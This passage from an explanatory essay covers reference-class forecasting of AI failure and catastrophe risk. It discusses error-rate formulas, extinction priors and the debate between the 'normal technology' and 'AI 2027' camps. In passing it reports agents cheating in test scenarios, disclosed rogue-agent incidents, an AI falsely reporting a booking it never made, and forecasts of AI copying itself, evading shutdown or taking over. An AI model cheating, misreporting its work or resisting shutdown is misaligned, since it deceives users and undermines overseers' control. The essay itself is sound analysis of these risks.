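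General-purpose models change more from one version to the next, and people start using them for different things. For instance, when Shen and colleagues moved from Claude Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5, most of the ethical gap between teams and single agents disappeared. An old version's record is still some evidence about the new one, and we can use the weighting formula to calculate how much by treating the old version as the broad class.

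Suppose the refund agent made errors on 0.2% of requests, and that past updates typically moved such a rate up or down by about 0.1 percentage points. Then k is about 2,000. The old record counts for as much as 2,000 requests to the new version, whether the old version handled 100,000 requests or 100 million, because the record's weight depends on how much versions differ. If the new version then makes 12 errors in its first 2,000 requests, the estimated error rate rises from 0.2% to 0.4%.

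This calculation suits a company that updates often and keeps good records. It is much less suitable for predicting advanced AI in general, because nobody knows how much models several generations from now will differ from today's. It also depends on the next update being typical, which may not be true of an update that lets the agent do something new, as when Waymo's cars began using freeways.

### Tests and ordinary work

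Waymo's miles come from real use, carrying passengers, while Gray Swan's figures come from scenarios that its staff designed to see whether agents would cheat. If one in 100 ordinary tasks offered a similar opportunity, and models took it as often as they did in the test, Gemini 3.8 Flash would cheat on about 0.6% of ordinary tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra on less than 0.01%. Nobody has measured how common such opportunities are, so the test is much better for comparing models than for predicting how often a customer will encounter cheating.

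Another limitation is that the thousands of runs cover only 25 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario are not independent cases. A model that cheats in 0.8% of runs might cheat occasionally in all 25 scenarios, or in a fifth of its runs in one of them. In the second case, its rate of cheating in practice would depend almost entirely on how often that situation came up.

Tests can also make a model look better than it will be in use. Problems in a physics test have definite answers and include the information needed to find them, whereas a customer asking for a refund may leave out the order number, misremember the date and lie about the damage.

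A company can avoid most of these problems by checking a random sample of its own agent's work. If reviewers carefully check 1,000 refunds and find 20 errors, the error rate is probably between 1.2% and 3.1%. For routine errors by a current model in its current job, this is better evidence than any comparison with payroll software or bank clerks, and it takes someone a few days to collect. The sample can't replace those comparisons for a disaster that happens once in a million refunds, or for a model that doesn't exist yet.

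### Incidents without exposure

Severe failures rarely turn up in a random sample, so people look for them in published incidents. By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Like most lists of AI failures, this one doesn't include how much work the agents did, so the rate of disclosed cases is unknown. It would be about one in 50,000 if the agents did a million tasks, or one in 50 million if they did a billion.

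The figure of 19 is also hard to interpret. It includes only cases that OpenAI noticed and chose to publish, so a company with better monitoring or more candour would look worse. The cases also differ in size, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

Crash reports for driverless cars show how much such definitions matter even when the law requires reporting. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 records from mid-2021 to the end of 2024, which fell to 977 incidents once they removed duplicates. They then excluded incidents that were not crashes, happened off public roads or involved a human at the wheel, along with two that lacked a usable description. That left 736, of which only 159 were serious enough that a person might have reported them to the police. Of those 159, 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver. A journalist could truthfully have reported almost any of these numbers, but Teoh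 and colleagues calculated a failure rate only from the last, because Waymo had published how many miles its cars had driven.

Teoh and colleagues want regulators to make every company report its driverless mileage each month, broken down by place and by whether a human was supervising. AI developers could similarly publish the number of tasks their agents perform, along with the type of task and the permissions the agent had.

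## Combining several classes into one estimate

When AI's own record is too short to give a failure rate, a forecaster can use more than one reference class. Kahneman advised looking at several, and some people have tried to combine the results into a single number. One of the most ambitious attempts is Zach Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), which collects reference classes for the damage that superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI) might do. (AGI is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person.) He wanted a prior, a probability to start from before considering the details of the case.

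### Six classes for an AI catastrophe

Freitas-Groff used six reference classes to estimate the chance that such an AI would cause human extinction and the share of humanity's resources it would come to control.

The reference class he trusted most was the arrival of a new dominant species. About half of all megafauna species (very large animals) died out after humans reached them. But humans are one of eight great ape species, and as far as he knew the other seven had caused no extinctions, so he also included the average extinction rate across all eight, about 6%. The average across some 450 primate species is 0.1%. Human-caused extinctions took thousands of years, and an AI might work much faster. For the first fifty years, he therefore gave equal weight to two scenarios. Either the AI acts as slowly as a biological species and causes almost none of this damage in that time, or it acts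 fast enough to cause all of it.

His second class was known threats to human survival, such as asteroids, exploding stars and biological attacks, for which scientists have at least partly empirical estimates. The third was governments and companies, which he treated as agents more intelligent than any individual. He used this class only for control of resources. Some of its measures are reasonable, such as US government spending as a share of the economy (44%), but others are odd, such as the share of people who are citizens of some state (99.9%), since being a citizen doesn't put a person's property under state control.

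For past inventions, he picked from a historical timeline those that people at the time might reasonably have feared would end humanity. For AI to date, he multiplied the rate of critical incidents in the AI Incident Database by the chance that such an incident would kill eight billion people. He estimated that chance by fitting curves to the death tolls of past incidents, but at most a few dozen incidents had killed anyone, and none of the curves passed a statistical test of fit. The choice of exposure unit was also a problem, because about 11% of major AI companies had had a critical incident, compared with 0.03% of all AI companies.

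The last class, product defects, is the closest of the six to ordinary reliability. Its estimates run from 59%, the share of car models recalled within fifty years, to about 1 in 5 billion, a rough chance of dying from recalled meat. The gap is large mostly because the first figure includes any recall and the second only deaths.

The table gives Freitas-Groff's averages for the chance of extinction within fifty years.

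| Class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| New dominant species | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Known extinction risks | 0.0054% | 0.00037% |
| Past inventions | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| AI to date | 0.072% | 0.14% |
| Product defects | 2.3% | 0.065% |
| All classes, weighted | 3.75% | 0.032% |

Depending on how he combined and interpreted the classes, the prior for extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The prior for the share of human resources under AI control ranged from 5% to 60%. He concluded that the risk of extinction is too large to dismiss as far-fetched, but that most of the classes don't support a probability above one half. This conclusion is fair, but it allows estimates that differ by a factor of nearly 1,700.

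### Events that have never happened

No invention has caused human extinction, so the observed frequency is zero. To avoid concluding that such an extinction is impossible, Freitas-Groff started from a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution. A Beta(a, b) distribution describes someone's uncertainty about an unknown rate as if they had already seen the event happen a times and fail to happen b times. Its mean is a/(a + b). After n inventions without an extinction, the estimate is 0.5/(n + 1), or 1/(2n + 2).

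The estimate depends heavily on what counts as one invention. Freitas-Groff's figures imply 9 broad categories of threatening invention, or 81 individual inventions. Counting categories gives 5% and counting individual inventions gives 0.6%, although both describe the same history. A Beta(1, 1) prior, which treats every rate as equally likely, would raise these estimates to 9% and 1.2%.

He also calculated how high the rate could be and still leave a 1% chance of such a clean record. It could be 40% for the 9 categories and 5.5% for the 81 inventions, so the record rules out very little if one counts by category.

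Freitas-Groff thinks the estimates of 5% and 0.6% are probably too high, because they start from a 50% chance of extinction and ignore everything else we know, including the hundreds of thousands of years that humans have survived. But the fact that no invention has wiped out humanity is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be here to count an invention that had.

Another approach is to extrapolate from smaller disasters. According to *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the probability of a catastrophe has been roughly inversely proportional to the share of the population it killed, and catastrophes that killed 10% happened about once in five centuries. If that pattern continued to 100%, extinction would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of happening each year, or about 1% over fifty years. But there is no good reason to assume it continues that far, because killing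 the last scattered survivors is probably much harder than killing most people.

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) object to relying on past events alone, because some of the harms AI could do have never happened and nobody has imagined others. They propose that one group write detailed scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. Their precedent is a US terrorism insurance programme that asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb spreading radioactive caesium over Atlanta.

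This could well reveal dangers that no reference class contains. But in the Atlanta exercise, the insurers took the bomb as given and estimated only the losses. Underwriters who also have to estimate the probability of an unprecedented AI disaster will have to either use a reference class or guess.

### Two ways to average

The combined estimate depends heavily on the method of averaging. In the last row of the table, the arithmetic mean of all the classes is 3.75%, which is more than 100 times the geometric mean of 0.032%.

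A smaller example shows why. Suppose one class suggests a 10% chance of disaster and another suggests 0.001%. The arithmetic mean is about 5%, because the small number adds almost nothing to the sum. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the product, is about 0.1%. A tenfold change in either number changes it by the same factor. Freitas-Groff averaged odds, p/(1 − p), instead of probabilities, but this makes little difference when p is small. He also used geometric means within each class before combining them, which widened the gap further.

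A single zero makes any geometric mean zero. Freitas-Groff therefore replaced each zero with the next smallest figure, a step statisticians call winsorising. This explains an oddity in the table. For AI to date, the geometric mean is higher than the arithmetic mean, because he replaced the zeros in one and left them in the other. (It is also higher than the maximum he lists for that class, apparently because he forgot to scale the maximum up from ten years to fifty.)

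The replacement can change the estimate enormously. One of his sixteen yearly figures for known extinction risks is an upper limit on the chance that the vacuum of space collapses, 1 in 10⁶⁶⁰. His summary shows this as zero, so the next smallest figure, 1 in 200 trillion, takes its place. With equal weights, the geometric mean of the sixteen is about 1 in 50 million a year. If he had kept the original figure, the mean would have been about 1 in 10⁴⁸, and nobody's view of AI should depend on that difference.

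Which mean to use depends on what the classes represent. If exactly one of them is the right guide and we don't know which, the probability of disaster is the arithmetic mean of their estimates, weighted by each class's chance of being right. In the example above, someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that the 10% figure is right can't consistently put the overall risk below 5%. The geometric mean makes more sense when every class roughly measures the same quantity, and each measurement is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low.

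Disputes about AI seem closer to the first situation, since people disagree about which class applies. That favours the arithmetic mean, but one alarming class can then dominate the result. A class with an estimate of 59% adds more than a percentage point even with only 2% of the weight.

### Weights that respond to evidence

Freitas-Groff chose his weights by judgement. He began with equal weights, reduced them for estimates that largely repeated one another, and adjusted them where he thought the case for a class was especially strong. A forecaster can also use evidence to change the weights, as Tom Davidson did in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Davidson was estimating when AGI would arrive, but the same method can be used to estimate whether it would be safe.

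He first treated each year since 1956, when AI research began, as a trial that could have produced AGI. With a Beta(1, 1) prior, 64 failed years give a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036. But the same prior implies that researchers had a 50% chance of succeeding in their first year and a 91% chance in their first ten, which is absurd for such an ambitious project.

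Davidson therefore used reference classes to choose a more sensible probability for the first year. If that probability is 1/N, then in his preferred version it falls to 1/(N + n) after n failed years. He drew on four classes:

- Technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, and derived figures from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 50.
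- Transformative technologies that scientific fields were pursuing in 2020. If each had a high chance of success, we would expect an implausible number of them to arrive within a decade. He took this to mean a probability below 1 in 100.
- Inventions that transformed work and society. These have been so rare that the probability should be below 1 in 130.
- Famous mathematical conjectures. Mathematicians have settled about 1 in 170 of the open ones each year.

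The conjectures had the best data, but Davidson thought they were the least like AGI. He found no formula that usefully combined the four classes, and settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with a best guess of 1 in 300. That gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Counting researchers' working years instead of calendar years raised it to 8%, and counting computing power raised it to 15%. His overall estimate was 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%.

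He did use a formula to adjust the weights on different starting assumptions. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to first-year probabilities of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. The chance of 64 failed years in a row is 12% on the first assumption, 61% on the second and 94% on the third. By Bayes' rule, the new weights should be proportional to these chances, which makes them about 7%, 36% and 56%. The estimate for 2036 then falls from 9.5% to 5.4%.

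Updating the weights on several classes can produce strange results if the starting assumptions are poor. In the discussion of *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI Timelines*, Davidson considers someone who gives 20% to AGI being impossible and 80% to the Beta(1, 1) prior. By 2020 the weight on "impossible" has risen above 90%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is only 1.6%. This happens because the Beta(1, 1) prior made AGI so likely to arrive early that its absence shifted most of the weight to "impossible". A forecaster who includes an extreme class to be fair to one side may therefore move the estimate toward the other.

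Davidson deliberately left out any evidence of how close AI was to the goal. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* accuses Open Philanthropy of having badly mistaken timelines around 2020, but its main example is a different estimate, which put AGI about thirty years away. Priors like Davidson's were meant only as starting points, and anyone who used his figure today without updating it would be ignoring years of much better evidence.

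### When no single class is right

The researcher Luke Muehlhauser has suggested saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that there are usually several. He recommends combining several models or reference classes and then adjusting for what is known about the particular case.

One of his examples is the speed at which a computer processor carries out instructions one after another. It rose for decades, then stalled around 2004 because ever smaller transistors leaked too much current. A forecaster who relied on the past trend would have expected it to keep rising. Engineers had described part of the problem in 1974, and the industry warned in its 2001 roadmap that progress could stall as early as 2003. But the speed targets in the industry's roadmaps stayed far too high for several more years. Knowing the causes helped engineers see that the trend might end, but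 they could not rule out that someone would find a way around the problem.

Muehlhauser also cites machine learning work by Monteith and colleagues, which points to a weakness in weights like Davidson's. A forecaster who uses such weights allows for uncertainty about which model is right but assumes that one of them is. Suppose half of a refund agent's requests are simple look-ups, which it gets wrong 0.1% of the time, as payroll software might. The other half require judgement, and it gets 5% of those wrong, as a tired clerk might. Its overall failure rate is about 2.6%. After a thousand requests, a forecaster who considers only 0.1% and 5% as possible overall rates will put almost all the weight on 5%, about twice the true rate. A forecaster who also considers mixtures of the two can arrive at the true rate.

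Combining classes suits AI agents well because they resemble software in some respects and employees in others. It is therefore better to ask how much of an agent's work resembles each than to ask which class the agent belongs to.

### Common failures and rare ones

How much the choice of reference class matters depends on how often the failure happens. For routine errors, suppose three classes suggest that a refund agent will get 0.1%, 1% or 5% of requests wrong, and that each class counts for as much as 100 trials. The company then supervises the agent on 1,000 requests and finds 8 errors. The weighting formula for broad and narrow classes gives an estimate of (8 + 100 × the class rate)/1,100.

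| Estimate from the class | Estimate after 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.74% |
| 1% | 0.82% |
| 5% | 1.18% |

The highest estimate was 50 times the lowest before the test and is only 1.6 times the lowest after it.

The company could also use the results to reweight the classes, as Davidson did. If the classes start with equal weights, the 1% class ends up with about 85% of the weight, the 0.1% class with 12% and the 5% class with 3%, which gives a combined estimate of 0.82%. A simple average of the three updated estimates gives 0.91%, so even the method of combining them now makes little difference.

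The result is more sensitive to how many trials each class counts for. If each counted for 1,000 instead of 100, the estimates after the test would run from 0.45% to 2.9%. But few people would have that much confidence in a comparison between an AI agent and something else.

For severe failures, however, testing may barely narrow the gap between estimates from different classes. Suppose one class gives an estimate of one disaster in 10,000 tasks, and another gives one in 10 million. We can write these as the priors Beta(1, 10⁴ − 1) and Beta(1, 10⁷ − 1). After 1,000 tasks without a disaster, the estimates are 1 in 11,000 and 1 in 10,001,000. The test has reduced the ratio between them only from 1,000 to about 900.

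Reweighting the classes doesn't help much either. A run of 1,000 tasks without a failure has a 91% chance under the pessimistic prior and almost 100% under the optimistic one, so it shifts equal weights only to about 48% for the pessimistic class and 52% for the optimistic one. The averaging method still matters a great deal. With equal weights, the arithmetic mean of the two failure rates is about 1 in 22,000 and the geometric mean is about 1 in 330,000.

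The two estimates would come within a factor of ten of each other after about 1.1 million clean tasks, and within a factor of two after about 10 million.

A single disaster would be far more informative. If one happened in the first 1,000 tasks, it would be about 800 times as likely under the pessimistic class as under the optimistic one, and the pessimistic class would end up with 99.9% of the weight. So a short test could show that the optimist is wrong, but not that the pessimist is.

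When failures are common, data soon outweigh the choice of class. Rare failures provide too little data for this, so someone's estimate of how likely a rare disaster is depends mostly on which class they chose.

### Whether weights hide the judgement

One objection is that the formulas make a series of guesses look like a calculation. Robin Hanson's *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) opens by contrasting an ideal mathematical paper, which states its assumptions at the start, with papers whose readers have to dig for them. In a discussion of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a guide to Davidson's report, one reader went further and called the first-trial probability useless because there is no clear first trial. Someone replied in the model's defense that its results depend mostly on that probability and the reference classes behind it. This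 is true, but it tends to support the objection, because Davidson chose those classes and judged their relevance himself.

The usual answer is that a person who picks one class is also making a judgement, and hiding it better. Someone who argues only from airliners has in effect given every other class a weight of zero. Freitas-Groff published his weights in a spreadsheet and invited readers to change them, and Davidson provided an online tool for the same purpose. That makes a sensitivity analysis possible, in which one changes the inputs and sees how far the answer moves. (Freitas-Groff makes a similar point in reply to the charge that people merely trade classes.)

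For example, one can take the arithmetic means of the five extinction classes, weight them equally, and then leave out one at a time.

| Classes included | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 2.6% | 0.48% |
| Without new dominant species | 1.6% | 0.25% |
| Without known extinction risks | 3.2% | 1.5% |

Leaving out the known extinction risks triples the geometric mean but raises the arithmetic mean by only a quarter. Two people who disagree about the result can now focus on whether AI is comparable to an asteroid and whether to use the arithmetic mean.

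However, a sensitivity analysis can only vary the inputs it contains. In the online discussion of *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a reader suggested that humans facing AI might be more like the Neanderthals facing *Homo sapiens* than like mammoths. Freitas-Groff replied that he had looked into this and found that perhaps one of about 18 human species had died out because of *Homo sapiens*. He thought the evidence was too unclear to give a number, so he left the class out and gave more weight to the arrival of new species in general. That may have been sensible, but readers could not have inferred his reason from the weight alone.

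Another reader worried that the low numbers would create a false sense of security, since AGI might differ from all of these classes in ways that make it more dangerous. Freitas-Groff had presented his figures as starting points, and said in the discussion that his own final probabilities were higher. The worry still seems reasonable, because people tend to repeat a number without the reasons for adjusting it.

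### Counting the same evidence twice

Classes can also overlap, so that one piece of evidence counts several times. Freitas-Groff's main table for the arrival of new species has 17 rows, but 14 of them come from the effects of one species, humans. Those rows differ in whether megafauna are counted by species or by genus, whether other large mammals and projected future losses are included, and what number of apes or primates the result is divided by, so they are closer to one observation than to 14. The same case can also fall into different classes. Biotechnology, for instance, is both a known extinction risk and an invention that people have feared.

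Double counting skews the average and also makes the forecaster too confident. In the refund example, suppose someone counts the systems behind the 5% class twice, under two names, so that 100 trials become 200. After the same 1,000 requests with 8 errors, the estimate is 1.5% instead of 1.18%. This mistake is tolerable, and its effect will shrink with more data.

Double counting does more harm when the failure is rare. If the forecaster lists the pessimistic class for disasters twice under different names and the optimistic one once, the geometric mean rises from about 1 in 330,000 to about 1 in 110,000, even though no evidence has been added.

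Freitas-Groff's remedy was to give less weight to estimates that largely repeat one another. Another remedy is to group related estimates, average within each group, and then average across groups. When estimates overlap only partly, the formula Kohli used for AI judges gives a rough idea of how much to discount them. Under this formula, three classes whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count as about one and a half independent ones. Nobody has measured such correlations for the reference classes people use for AI, so forecasters have to judge the size of the discount themselves. But they can at least check whether merging two similar classes changes the answer.

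## How the parties to the dispute choose their classes

Someone has to decide which reference classes to include before any formula can combine them. People who argue about AI have disagreed about which to include for more than twenty years, and most of the arguments they use today appeared in a few online exchanges between 2005 and 2012.

### An obvious class or an invented one

In October 2005, Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed Kahneman and Lovallo's work on the outside view on a mailing list. Yudkowsky thought no outside view could show when AI would arrive, because nothing in the past was similar enough. Hanson suggested that even this case fit into a class of past predictions about events the forecaster considered unprecedented. One could count how many of these predictions came true and how long they took, then use their other features to refine the estimate.

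Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, replied that if a class isn't immediately obvious, people can't make one up and call the result an outside view. He suspected that Hanson had a good idea of what the data would show before choosing the class. He said the class could also have been predictions about technology or, he joked, predictions by people whose names end in N. There was also no ready-made list of such predictions, so whoever compiled one would have to decide what belonged on it, and would more easily remember the cases that suited their thesis.

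In a reply also headed *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) accepted that leaving out cases because of their effect on the answer could bias that answer. But he thought the inside view was so often bad that even a crude outside view would usually be a big improvement.

The evidence for that comes mostly from projects and political events that resemble earlier ones, so it gives only limited support to a class like Hanson's. The success rate in his class also depends heavily on which cases the compiler includes. A physicist who foresaw the atomic bomb would raise it, and a doomsday prophet would lower it. Hanson described the data one would need but did not collect them.

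Yudkowsky developed his objection as a dialogue in *The Outside View's Domain* (2008). His Plato argues that life must follow death as waking follows sleep, and accuses anyone who points out a difference between the two cases of taking the inside view. Plato's opponent, Phaecrinon, asks why death isn't more like a candle that burns down and stays out. He suggests that the outside view may not give a good estimate for a new thing when people can think of many different classes for it.

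Plato reasonably answers that if people are allowed to argue about the class, the manager of every late software project will claim that it belongs with the projects that finished on time. He adds that a poor estimate may still be the best one available. Phaecrinon replies that common sense can tell a software project from a philosophical puzzle, which is true but doesn't help when two sensible people disagree about AI. He also replies, more convincingly, that people who argue about how a thing works can at least test each other's predictions, whereas two people with different "self-evident" classes have no way to continue the argument.

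### Reference class tennis

By early 2010, the idea that AI might improve itself and transform the world had at least three rival reference classes. The blogger taw put it among beliefs in a coming new world, which had supposedly never come true. Hanson compared it with earlier jumps in the rate of growth. Yudkowsky disliked the exercise, but in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) he named the class he would choose if he had to.

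| Proposed by | Reference class | Past members | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| taw | Beliefs in a coming new world | Prophecies such as the Book of Daniel | Nothing much will happen |
| Hanson | New modes of growth | Animal brains, humans, farming, industry | The whole economy will speed up |
| Yudkowsky | Changes in how complex things come about | The origin of life, the start of human design | Forecasts based on the past will be far too cautious |

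He called this kind of dispute "reference class tennis", because each side answers the other's class with one of its own. He pointed out that a correct forecast would not show that anyone had chosen their class well. People will say that AI was like farming if the economy speeds up, or like a failed prophecy if nothing happens.

Only taw's class has enough members to give a frequency. But its members are beliefs, so it is relevant only if people believe in transformative AI for much the same reasons that others believed in prophecies. The other two classes have only four and two members, and are really analogies.

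Yudkowsky's main complaint was that people used the term "outside view" to end discussions. Hanson thought this was unfair to him, since he had spent much time debating the details of AI. He argued that inside and outside views differ only in degree. Outside views rely on surface features already known to be useful, while inside views rely on more theoretical concepts and longer chains of inference. He wanted Yudkowsky to defend concepts such as "self-improving" by looking at how well others had used them to make predictions.

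The argument resumed in 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the research institute where Yudkowsky worked. Karnofsky thought advanced AI could be a tool like Google Maps, which suggests a route and leaves the driving to the user. Yudkowsky replied that Google Maps is far simpler than a human brain, and that a closer example was the program that won Netflix's $1 million prize for predicting which films people would like. He argued that because it blended 107 algorithms, it would be much harder to work out why it recommended a particular film. Karnofsky suspected that its engineers had good ways of finding out.

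In the same discussion, Yudkowsky gave three signs of reference class tennis. Everyone has a different favourite class, the new case differs from the old ones more than they differ from one another, and people cite their class as if it left nothing to discuss. One reader objected that this makes reference class tennis a mistake by definition, so nobody will admit to it. The reader added that refusing to use a reference class still puts AI in one, the class of things best predicted from their details.

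Developers have since built both systems that only advise, as Karnofsky expected, and agents that search, buy and edit files on their own. A company's choice between them is a design decision, which a reference class for "AI" could not have settled.

### What people mean by "outside view"

In 2021 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo proposed that people stop using the term "outside view". He had heard it applied to reference classes, but also to extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. He worried mainly that people were using the good reputation of reference classes to support methods that the experiments had never tested.

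Yudkowsky predicted that people who stopped saying "outside view" would just call the same things "reference class forecasting". Kokotajlo thought that would still be progress, because listeners would naturally ask which class was being used and why it was the best one. Another reader had rarely been confused by the term "outside view" and, like Muehlhauser, only wanted people to say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view". A third found it useful to distinguish broadly between arguments based on patterns and arguments based on mechanisms. A later reviewer complained that the slogan "taboo the outside view" had generally not helped conversations.

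Kokotajlo's proposal seems right for arguments about reliability, where the difference between a count and a hunch matters a lot. But it does not stop people from choosing a convenient class and describing it accurately.

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, made that complaint about analogies in 2024. An analyst had compared training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming at first but tear your face off as an adult. Barnett asked why she hadn't chosen a golden retriever. He had the same doubt about a popular comparison with evolution, which selected humans for having descendants but produced people who often care about other things. People who use this comparison conclude that an AI may not adopt the goal its developers train it for. Barnett thought one could just as well compare training to how a person learns over a lifetime, which might suggest a better outcome.

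Barnett accepted that the chimpanzee example can show that something is possible, but objected to treating it as evidence that it is likely. Some readers defended the example as a reply to people who assume that an AI, like a child, will turn out well if we treat it well. Another reader pointed out that Barnett's own forecast, which he described as a simple extension of current trends, also depended on a judgement about what AI resembles. Barnett proposed looking for every relevant case, not just those that evoke the preferred picture, and then calculating a base rate.

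One reader suggested judging a reference class by how hard it is for people to counter it with a rival class. Waymo's crash record on city streets does fairly well by this test if the question is about Waymo's cars on city streets, but no class for advanced AI as a whole does.

### Normal technology or a new kind of agent

The most prominent current version of the dispute began in April 2025, when two groups published long and widely read forecasts. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor class AI with electricity, computers and the internet. They admit that AI differs from these in obvious ways but consider it similar enough to follow the same patterns, unless there is specific evidence that it won't.

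Narayanan and Kapoor choose their reference class by how technologies spread. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came about forty years after Edison's first power station, once companies had redesigned factories around production lines and changed how people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread just as slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a tool from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, which did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect an infection.

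They use other comparisons for other outcomes. For accidents, they prefer nuclear power to nuclear weapons, because a country that runs unsafe reactors suffers most of the harm itself and so has little reason to race. They leave military AI out of their analysis. Some uses of AI may be like transport, where people can usually trace an injury to a product, and others like social media, where they usually can't. Matching the class to the outcome is good practice, but it also makes the comparison easier to criticise, because an agent that breaks into foreign computers does harm in other countries.

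In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and his colleagues describe a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far exceeds human ability. They compare advanced AI with people more than with machines. If an AI can learn, adapt and coordinate with others as well as the best humans, it can move on to new tasks as quickly as it automates old ones, and people don't need to redesign a factory around it.

The two groups have since replied to each other. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title, but that they had wanted to offer an alternative to treating AI as an exception. Kokotajlo's group disputed six of their claims in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. These included that AI will spread slowly and that people can make it safe by limiting what it can do, without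 solving how to give it the right goals.

Other critics accept the comparison for one outcome but not another. In a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the normal-technology side acknowledges that many readers find its framework useful for the economy but unconvincing about safety. It replies that the two arguments are separate because only the economic one depends on slow adoption. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects that AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did, which could be true even if AI spread no faster than electricity.

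### Where the two groups agree

Members of both groups met at a workshop in July 2025 and spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future. To their surprise, they found none. In November they published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and cheaper. They also agreed that if developers built and deployed strong AGI within ten years, it would not be normal at all.

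Both groups accept both reference classes and disagree about when AI will move from one to the other. The three *AI 2027* authors who signed the statement gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think developers can build it in a laboratory. They expect it to require long experience in the real world, which would limit the pace of development.

None of the statement's signatories would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't be trusted to book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. A human travel agent may choose an inconvenient flight but won't book one to London by mistake. An AI might get lost on the website and then report a booking it never made. All the signatories thought AI could do well on average and still, at its worst, behave much worse than any human, so it might remain unsuitable for work that requires very high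 reliability. Kokotajlo's group expected developers to fix such flaws within about ten years and possibly within five, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected it to take much longer.

Part of this disagreement is about definitions. An AI counts as strong AGI only if it is at least as reliable as the best humans. This requirement delays the date of strong AGI until AI is that reliable, but it isn't evidence that AI will become reliable.

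Both groups have said something about what would change their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor consider their thesis more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself without human help. According to a comment in the discussion of *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan also said he would revise his view significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. That period is nearly over. Agents can now do long software tasks, though not reliably. Because the test doesn't specify how general the assistant must be or how often it may fail, either side could claim to have been right.

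### What survives discussion

Discussion has done little to narrow disagreement about catastrophic risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Among the experts, a quarter gave 12% or more and another quarter gave 0.25% or less. Participants had months and a financial incentive to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

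The institute then ran a smaller study to find out why. It recruited 22 people who disagreed about AI risk, divided into a worried group of AI specialists and a sceptical group of mostly superforecasters. It asked them to work together to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their views. Neither group had moved far towards the other by the end, when the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

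One of the best questions was whether independent evaluators would discover, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that the answer to one of the top questions would, on average, narrow the twenty-point gap by only about one percentage point.

The groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Much of the disagreement that remained after discussion was therefore about this century.

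The sceptics and the worried group also disagreed partly about reference classes. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group tended to start from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones. These are close to the two classes in the argument over normal technology. The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how common either starting point is. The groups also differed in profession, which may explain some of the disagreement.

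In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from disagreements like these that governments shouldn't rely on the probabilities. They argue that human extinction from AI has no reference class. They think animal extinctions and the industrial revolution provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

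Narayanan and Kapoor explain why a good record of forecasting events such as elections doesn't show that someone has chosen the right class for a rare event such as a catastrophe. Suppose two forecasters always know the true probability, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. That forecaster will exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk 10,000-fold. Yet if the events they forecast have true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take around 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the other forecaster would score better under a logarithmic rule, and around a trillion under the Brier score.

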